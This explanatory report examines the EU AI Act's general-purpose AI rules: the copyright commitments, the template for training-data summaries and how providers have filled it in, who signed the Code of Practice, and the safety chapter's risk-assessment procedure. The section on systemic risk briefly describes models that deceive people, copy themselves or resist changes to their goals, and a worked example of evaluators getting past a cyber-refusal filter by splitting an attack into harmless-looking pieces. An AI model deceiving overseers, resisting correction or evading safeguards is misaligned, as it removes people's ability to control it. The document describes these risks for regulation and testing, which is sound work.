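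The commitments on access and opt-outs apply only to crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. If a signatory downloads a dataset that somebody else scraped, the Code only notes that copyright law still applies. It also doesn't commit signatories to removing a work from existing training data if the rightsholder opts out later. Publishers may worry that opting out of training will make them harder to find on Google, but the Code only encourages companies with search engines to prevent this.

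Bruegel (2025), an economics think tank in Brussels, thought the third draft of the Code was still too restrictive on copyright, though it agreed that developers should not train on pirated content or let models reproduce protected works directly.

The fourth measure requires signatories to take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Providers of open-source models only have to alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. Finally, signatories must name a contact point for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of the chapter. They must deal with complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", but the Code sets no deadline.

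### What the summary template requires

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a training summary began to apply. Unlike the Code, the template is mandatory. It covers data from every stage of training, including data not protected by copyright, and has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider processed the data.

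| Subject | What the provider discloses | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model, launch date, languages, latest date of collection, and a size range for each type of data | The exact size and mix of the data |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link; a general description of the others | The names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | Who the rightsholders are |
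| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a description | Names that are not public |
| Scraped data | Its crawlers and their behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the most-scraped domains | Individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which of its services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated the data | How much it used |
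| Data processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its filters that are trade secrets |

Another field covers anything else, such as books the provider scanned itself. The size ranges are very broad. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type the provider used.

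The rule on domains is the most useful for rightsholders. A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took. A provider that scraped 2 million domains, for example, must list 200,000 of them. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it would list only 1,000 of the same 2 million.

MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The better reading is that a provider must list 10% of all domains, not just the few giant sites that together supplied 10% of the content, as a provider might prefer. The template refers to 10% of "all domain names", and the limit for small companies is also a number of domains.

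The rule also does not cover public datasets, which is a larger gap. Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a provider can report it by name without listing the sites inside it. A company that took all its web data from such archives would not have to list any domains.

Providers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further on new data, they update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

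### A full summary and a thin one

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade summaries using up to 242 questions about each one. They scored transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it) separately. They treated the template's optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a provider broke the law.

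The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest in the researchers' first round, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The developers followed the template closely, filled in every field or marked it as not applicable, and received full marks for their account of public datasets. The only fault the researchers mention is that the summary includes some irrelevant details.

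OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also follows the template but contains much less information. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, without stating which of its many versions it used. The template has "Yes" and "No" boxes for whether the provider has licences from rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and described its partnerships in general terms.

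In the field for the most-scraped domains, OpenAI listed categories, such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", rather than domain names. A publisher cannot tell from this whether its own site is included. OpenAI did name its crawler, GPTBot, which publishers can block in robots.txt. But it gave the period of data collection as about March 2013 to May 2026, and OpenAI was founded only in December 2015, so somebody else must have crawled at least some of the data.

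The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a research project committed to openness has few commercial secrets to protect. Still, OpenAI should have included the domain list, because the template explicitly requires it.

### Who has published summaries

For the first few months, the largest developers published no summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral in late 2025 for releasing new models with only brief descriptions of their data. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements.

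In a later piece from March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz pointed out that small teams had published summaries without being overburdened. They suspected that large companies were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not enforce the duty. The dates of the summaries support this suspicion. For example, the first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is from 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

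In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported that it had found 39 public summaries of training data by 7 August and thought 20 more were missing. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. Many summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its other model documentation.

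Later in August, the Commission formally asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions.

At the start of December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, of which the researchers had graded 64. In August they had found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had now published some too. The grades varied widely:

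| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The number of models without a summary had also risen, to 46. About two thirds of the identified models had a summary in August, and a slightly smaller share had one in December. Some of the 46 may not need their own, because one summary can cover several versions of a model if the training data is the same. OpenAI, for instance, has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders do not know whether the two share a pre-training run.

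Enforcement seems to have persuaded most large developers to publish something, but it has not yet persuaded them to complete the most informative fields.

### Too coarse for authors, too revealing for developers

Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, had proposed a more detailed template than the Commission's. Before anyone had used the Commission's version, Open Future complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had accepted broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

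For an individual author, the lack of detail about works matters more. Suppose a novelist publishes stories on her own small website. The site is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains, and even if it were, she would not learn which stories the provider had used. If a pirated copy of her novel was in a private dataset, the provider might not have to name the dataset. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. It also points out that courts can order a company to disclose information, but the novelist would first have to start a case with little evidence.

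The Commission argues in its defence that the Act requires only a summary. Recital 107 describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", which is hard to reconcile with a list of every work.

Developers object that the template exposes trade secrets. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Rivals could learn from a list of domains which sources a successful developer considered worth collecting. This is a good reason not to publish the exact mix of data or the filtering methods, which the template does not require, but a weaker reason to withhold the domains. Website operators can already see in their logs when OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, visits, and the list would not show how much weight OpenAI gave each site. Developers have another motive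 for secrecy, since a list of domains would help rightsholders sue them.

### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where someone makes a copy normally governs the copying. If a company copies a novelist's stories onto servers in California, US law determines whether it infringed her copyright, even if the company later trains a model on them and sells it in France.

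Recital 106 of the AI Act implies that providers must comply with EU copyright rules wherever they train their models. The aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with weaker rules. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais argued in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) that the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

Company A could argue that EU copyright law does not apply to copying in California, so a policy of complying with that law requires nothing there. It could add that a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty. The counterargument is that Article 53 sets a condition for selling models in the EU, much as cars sold there must meet EU emissions standards wherever they were built. On this view, the AI Office could fine company A for ignoring the novelist's opt-out, but she could not sue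 the company in France for the copying in California.

The reply is more convincing, because Article 53 itself mentions opt-outs, and the duty would achieve little if it did not apply to the many large developers that train in the US. The dispute matters less for signatories, because their commitments on crawling have no geographical limit. A signatory that ignored robots.txt in California would breach the Code. A provider such as xAI, which has not signed the copyright chapter, has more reason to contest the point.

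The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on this issue. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google Ireland*, in which a Hungarian operator of news websites complains about Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that he recommended the Court refuse to answer the two questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. A list of scraped domains could have provided such evidence.

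*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) still discusses these questions at length, including whether EU law can protect works against training abroad. Szpunar thinks training involves copying protected works, but argues that exempting it would neither conflict with the normal exploitation of those works nor unreasonably harm rightsholders. That argument favours developers who rely on the text-and-data-mining exception. However, he says some of his views on hypothetical questions are provisional, and the Court does not have to follow him. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

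If the Court follows Szpunar's advice, it will rule only on Gemini's answers. Gemini retrieves news articles from the web as it responds to a user, and Szpunar concluded that this can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Publishers could then have a claim in the EU regardless of where Google trained the model. The training summary would do little to help them, because providers do not have to include material that a model only retrieves while answering.

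## Signing the Code of Practice or proving compliance another way

Every provider has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 but can choose how to show that it meets them. It can sign and follow the Code of Practice, or design its own measures and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Most of the leading American developers have signed all or part of the Code, but Meta and the Chinese developers have not.

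### What the Code can prove

Article 53(4) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they meet the first-tier duties, until a harmonised standard replaces it. Article 55(2) does the same for the systemic-risk duties. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

Their finding concerns the text of the Code, not the conduct of any company that signs it. Suppose a signatory runs every evaluation the Code calls for but overlooks an obvious way to get its model to give instructions for making a pathogen. Its adherence to the Code would be good evidence that it had met Article 55, but the Commission could still conclude that it had not. Signing also does not protect a company from copyright lawsuits.

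The AI Omnibus changed who would assess a revised code. Originally, the AI Office and the Board had to assess it together. Under *Article 56* as amended, the Commission assesses it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The member states, which are represented on the Board, therefore now have only an advisory role, although the Commission would need a good reason to ignore their advice.

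### How a harmonised standard would differ

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standardisation organisation writes at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The Code creates no such presumption, but a signatory can offer its adherence as evidence, which the Commission assesses case by case.

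The difference may be small in practice. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) understood the AI Office to say that it would treat signatories that follow the Code as complying with the Act. But this policy would not bind a court, and the Commission could change it.

There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested one when the Code came out, and it does not appear to have done so since. Standards for high-risk systems have also been slow to arrive. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), the Commission's AI Omnibus proposal made the later start of the high-risk rules conditional on standards being available.

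The Code is temporary but has no obvious end date. The European Commission plans to review it at least every two years, so the first review should come by July 2027. For the safety duties, these reviews probably give the Code an advantage over a standard, because methods of testing models change quickly and standards take years to write.

### What a provider gains by signing

Signing is simple. A senior executive, or somebody else with the authority to bind the company, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, and companies that only plan to develop a general-purpose model can sign too. The consequences are less simple:

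| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission looks at first | Whether the provider follows the Code | Whether the provider's own measures satisfy the Act |
| What the provider has to explain | How it has carried out its commitments | What it does instead, and why that is enough |
| Requests for information and for access to models | Probably fewer | Probably more, throughout the model's life |
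| If the Commission imposes a fine | It can take the provider's commitments into account when setting the amount | The provider has no commitments under the Code to point to |
| Signatory Taskforce | Can join | Cannot join |

The main benefit of signing the Code is predictability, because it turns the vague duties in Article 55 into a list of steps that the Commission has already accepted. The main drawback is that signatories publicly commit to some steps that the Act does not mention. Paul, Weiss expected companies to weigh the two, and noted that they could also use the Code as general guidance without signing it.

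Companies that signed early also got a benefit that has now expired. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission's documents differ on how firm the promise was. In one, the AI Office "will not" consider such a company to have broken its commitments, while in the *General FAQ* it will "not necessarily" do so. The Commission said it would enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026, so a company that signs today should not expect the same leniency.

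It is too early to know whether signatories face fewer demands. The Commission sent formal questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026, when its list of signatories had 22 names, so at least nine recipients were not on the list. Nobody has published a comparison of the questions sent to signatories and non-signatories.

### What a non-signatory has to show

A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they fulfil its duties. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code.

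Suppose company A has not signed, and its practice differs from the Code in two ways. First, it takes up to 30 days to answer questions from downstream providers, while the Code allows 14. The company could point out that Article 53 sets no deadline and that its customers already get a detailed account of each model's limitations. If that account is good, the AI Office would have little reason to object.

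The second difference is harder to defend. Company A uses only its own staff to evaluate its models, although the Code normally calls for outside evaluators. It could argue that Article 55 permits this, and that its testers report to the board rather than to the people who built the model. The AI Office might reasonably reply that employees still depend on the company for their jobs. Company A would then have to produce better evidence, such as detailed test records, or let the AI Office examine the model.

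The Commission warns non-signatories to expect more requests of both kinds, including questions about how they modify their models after release, because it knows less about how they comply. That reason is fair, since signatories to the safety chapter send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model without being asked. The extra work is still a disadvantage of not signing.

A provider can also sign only part of the Code. The Commission confirmed this a week after publishing the final text, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out* (2025). A provider that leaves out a chapter must prove compliance with the corresponding duties in another way.

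The legal basis for signing only the safety chapter, as xAI has done, is weak. Article 56(7) lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, but it does not mention providers that sign the safety chapter alone. This probably won't matter as long as the Commission accepts partial signatures, because companies have little reason to challenge an option that benefits them.

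A company that leaves out the Code's transparency chapter can work from Annexes XI and XII instead, which already list most of what the chapter covers. The safety chapter would be much harder to replace, because the company would first have to work out for itself what Article 55 requires.

### Breaking a commitment or withdrawing

The Commission says that the Code "does not impose obligations". It follows that breaking a commitment is not in itself a breach of the Act. To fine a signatory, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had also breached the Act.

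If a signatory took 30 days to answer company B's question about Italian CVs, for example, it would have broken the Code's 14-day commitment. The legal question would be whether company B had the information that Article 53 entitles it to. If company B lacked that information, the signatory could hardly argue that 14 days was unreasonable, having agreed to it. If company B had the information, the signatory would probably have done nothing illegal, but the AI Office would have reason to check more closely whether it was keeping its other commitments.

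A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Commission's guidance mentions no notice period or penalty. The company would keep all its duties under the Act and would have to prove compliance another way. The AI Office would still have what it had learned about the company's models and safety practices, which would make it awkward for the company to adopt weaker measures and defend them as adequate.

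Companies can also leave the Code less openly, by not signing an updated version. When the Code changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version. It is unclear what happens to a company that signed the July 2025 version but declines to sign the next one.

### Who has signed

The Commission's public list has changed considerably since August 2025, but none of the large developers has left it.

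| Date | Full signatories | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| Early February 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta joined; Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing disappeared |
| September 2026 | 21 | None |

xAI appears separately throughout, as a signatory of the safety chapter only. This explains why some counts are higher by one. The European Commission's original list also included a company called Re-AuditIA, whose place re-inventa later took, apparently under a new name.

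The Commission has not explained why eight names disappeared from its online list of signatories. They were already missing on 1 August 2026, the day before its enforcement powers began. None of the eight is known for developing large models, so the most likely explanation is that they had no duties for which they needed the Code. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them before it had to start checking whether signatories kept their commitments.

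The fall from 28 to 21 is therefore weak evidence of declining support. The companies that matter most for systemic risk, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, have been on the list from the start. No new signature or withdrawal seems to have become public between September and early December 2026, although the Commission notes that new signatories may not appear on the list immediately.

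### Refusals and reservations

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The company also claimed that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

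The Commission says that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones, and that Meta must comply with the Act whether or not it signs. Meta is right that the Code contains steps that the Act does not, such as the 14-day limit, but it is free to decline them. Its complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing. A company that relies on Article 55 alone knows less about what the Commission will accept than one that also relies on the Code. A signatory faces some uncertainty about how the AI Office will interpret its commitments, but it can leave the Code if it dislikes the interpretation.

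Meta seems to object to the contents of this Code rather than to voluntary codes in general. In the summer of 2026 it accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as De Biase reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026).

xAI objected to part of the Code. It supported the safety chapter but called the copyright measures overreach, and thought that other parts would harm innovation.

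Google signed the whole Code despite similar concerns. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe. It said it was signing in the hope that the Code "as applied" would give Europeans access to good AI tools. By signing, Google joined the discussions about how to apply the Code, while Meta remained free to choose other measures.

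No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, and none seems to have explained publicly why. Some may have less to gain from signing. Many publish their models' weights under permissive licences, so the open-source exemption may already free them from the duties that the transparency chapter covers, unless their models have systemic risk. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have still published summaries of their training data, which the Act requires.

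### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce in February 2026 to help signatories apply the Code consistently. It chairs the taskforce, and most signatories have joined. According to Werner's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (2026), members discuss how to carry out the commitments, consider new research and may comment on draft guidance. The taskforce is modelled on a similar body under the EU's code on disinformation.

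The Taskforce has to meet only once a year, but it held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, less than six months after it began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told members that companies should use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Some companies include these clauses in their safety frameworks so that they can go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one.

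The AI Office also reminded signatories that they must publicly tell rightsholders how their crawlers follow robots.txt and what else they do to respect opt-outs. Three weeks later, some companies had still not named their crawlers.

Such discussions are useful because the Code leaves a lot open, and each of the 22 companies could otherwise interpret it differently. The drawback is that the AI Office develops its interpretation in meetings with the companies it supervises. Taskforce members may gather views from outsiders, and the AI Office has promised to register meetings and publish high-level summaries, but the summaries leave out commercially confidential matters. Meta and the Chinese developers also don't take part, although the AI Office may later compare their measures with the Code as the Taskforce interprets it.

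### Whether the Code is binding in practice

A voluntary code can become binding in practice if the regulator uses it to judge everybody, and there are some signs of this. A non-signatory that writes a gap analysis has to justify each difference from the Code, while a signatory does not have to justify the Code itself. The law firm Paul, Weiss suggested in 2025 that even companies that did not sign might want to consult the Code, since future investigators could use it as a baseline.

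Mätzler concluded from the first formal requests for information that the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". If he is right, the AI Office takes the chapters as its starting point even for companies that rejected them, though the Act requires those companies only to comply with its own articles.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the commitment's purpose, and then gives companies a detailed checklist. Its summary describes what the Code requires of "providers", although the Code requires nothing of providers that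 have not signed. This is probably loose wording, which is an easy mistake to make because most of the leading developers have signed.

Companies also use the Code as a reference point. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. OpenAI had signed the Code, so its example is little evidence of the pressure on companies that have not.

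Meta is the best evidence on the other side, because it has stayed outside the Code for more than a year without giving up on the EU market. On 30 November 2026, the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its Muse agent (Κωστάκη, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, 2026). The Commission also only suggests the gap analysis, so a provider can present its case another way. If the Commission fined a non-signatory, it would have to defend the fine in court under the Act, and showing that the company had departed from the Code would not be enough.

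The Code probably matters most where the Act is vaguest. The AI Office can check a company's documentation against the Act's annexes without the Code. But to decide whether a company has done enough about systemic risk, the Office needs a standard to compare the company's work with, and the Code is the only detailed text it has endorsed. A company that uses a different method will find it hard to show that the method is adequate without showing that it works about as well as the Code's. The Code therefore comes close to setting a minimum level of effort on safety for all companies, though non-signatories can still choose different steps to reach it.

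The Commission could approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU, but it does not appear to have done so. The Act does not specify what general validity would change. On one reading, the Code would become the only way to demonstrate compliance, and Meta would lose its chosen option of proving compliance another way. That would be drastic, because companies helped write the Code on the understanding that it was voluntary, and it could make them much less cooperative when the Commission next wants to revise it.

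## Assessing and reducing systemic risks

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and reduce the risks that could come from developing, selling or using them. It does not specify which risks to look for or how much testing is enough.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, written by nine of the 13 experts who led the Code's drafting, turns these duties into a 40-page procedure. A signatory first writes a framework that covers all its models. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them, compares the results with limits it set in advance, adds safeguards, decides whether to go ahead, and reports to the AI Office. It keeps monitoring the model after release.

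### The Safety and Security Framework

In its Safety and Security Framework, a company explains how it will decide whether a model is safe enough. The core of the document is a set of risk tiers, or levels of dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. The company justifies its tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and says whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions.

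The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before launch. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to launch in July, its deadline is 29 March. Because the duty to notify can arise before training ends, a company new to these rules may have to define its tiers before it knows how its model will score, which makes it harder to choose limits that suit the results. The company can change the tiers later, but it must record how and why in a changelog.

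A month after the Code came out, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an example framework for companies to adapt (METR, 2025). It cautioned that the example might not represent its idea of a good framework.

### The four specified risks and how others are added

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: the model could enable an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to build or much more harmful.
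- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding security flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

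The first draft of the Code listed the automation of AI research as a separate risk. The final version covers models that autonomously create or improve AI models under the risk of loss of control. The final list of risks contains little about fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the list as a provisional compromise.

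The company must also look for other systemic risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It considers what it knows about its own and similar models, along with relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel. It then identifies which risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

Suppose company A learns that many teenagers use its model as a companion and that some have become dependent on it. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples, and with millions of users the harm could clearly spread. The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, which is harder to establish because people can become attached to a simple chatbot too. Company A would have to consider whether its model's skill at long, personal conversations makes the problem substantially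 worse. If so, the company must analyse this risk too, but it can use criteria other than tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

### Analysing a risk

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyber offence scenario, for example, a criminal gang might use the model to shut down hospitals and demand ransoms. In risk modelling, the company then breaks the scenario into steps: finding a flaw in a hospital's network, getting in, spreading through it and avoiding detection. It uses evaluations to find out which steps the model can perform or speed up, and outside research to find out how often gangs already succeed without the model.

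Evaluations can range from question sets to "uplift studies", which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. They must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities nobody predicted. Testers need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

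The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Suppose its analysts think that the model would lead to 20 more attempted attacks on hospitals a year, that 5% of them would succeed, and that each success would cost €50 million. The expected damage is:

20 × 0.05 × €50 million = €50 million a year

All three inputs are uncertain, but a reviewer can see from the calculation which assumptions matter. However, the Code does not require numbers, and a company can rate the risk as "moderate" instead.

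This freedom makes companies hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. It also found that they pay less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which can change a model's risk considerably. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological weapons.

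### Independent evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. These evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models, and must not depend on the signatory financially or otherwise. The Code does not expressly forbid signatories to pay them, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to qualify.

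A company does not need external evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and could not appoint any, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but a company could abuse it by offering too little time or access for qualified evaluators to accept. The AI Office should ask who applied and why the company turned them down.

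The second exception covers "similarly safe or safer" models. The company compares the new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher apart from negligible or harmless differences, and if nothing else about it suggests a materially greater risk. A small, cheap version of an existing model would often qualify.

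A reference model must normally have been through the full procedure itself, but a model on the market before 10 July 2025 also qualifies if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A later model can still be exempt from outside testing on the basis of one that was never assessed under the Code. This matters less as models advance, because few new flagship models score as low as one from early 2025.

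After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

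### One model and one cyber tier

For each of the four specified risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then compare the evaluation results with these tiers, adding a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model, and people finding ways around the safeguards.

Suppose company A tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on 100 simulated corporate networks. In its framework, a model reaches tier 2 if it can take over 20% of the networks without human help, and tier 3 if it can take over 50%. Company A will release a tier 2 model only if safeguards reduce the share of networks that users can take over with it to below 20%. It will not release a tier 3 model.

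The company tests a version of its new model that does not refuse requests, and the model takes over 14 networks. That is below tier 2, but 100 networks is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22% (the top of a 95% confidence interval). Company A's earlier models also became about half as good again at such tasks in the six months after release, as users built better tools for them. With both adjustments, the result is:

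22% × 1.5 = 33%

Company A therefore treats the model as tier 2. It trains the model to refuse to help with attacks and adds a filter that checks requests and answers. Outside evaluators then try to get past these safeguards. They split each attack into harmless-looking pieces and take over 12 networks, which comes to about 30% after the same adjustments. This is above the limit, so the company cannot release the model yet.

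Company A adds monitoring that links suspicious requests from the same account, then repeats the assessment. This time the evaluators take control of two networks, or about 11% after the adjustments. The company decides to offer the model through its own servers and not to publish the weights, because anybody who downloaded them could remove the refusals and run the model without the filter or the monitoring.

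Without the safety margin, the original 14% would have been below tier 2, and company A could have released the model with no cyber safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify how large it must be.

OpenAI faced a decision like this in 2026. Under its main internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI first said that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety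 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, one of the safeguards at this level, at about 20%.

### The Model Report and monitoring after release

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. For example, Company A might write that its justification would no longer hold if somebody published a reliable way to bypass the filter. The report also includes all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. In it, the company also describes how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

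| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch |
| Give the AI Office the framework or an update | Five business days after approving it |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months from launch, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By launch |
| Update the report because of a deliberate change to the model | Before releasing the change |
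| Update the report for another reason, such as a serious incident | Within a reasonable time |
| Update the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Give the AI Office an updated report | Five business days after approving it |

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. It must still send, without delay, an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office does not have to approve either version before launch, so this is not a licensing system. People may already have been using the model for three weeks when the AI Office receives the full justification.

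The public may see even less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information.

After release, the company collects evidence about how people use the model, for instance through user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of online forums. If company A later wants to let its model run programs on users' computers, its earlier tests may no longer reflect what the model can do. It would have to repeat the full assessment and update the report before releasing the feature.

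### How published frameworks compare

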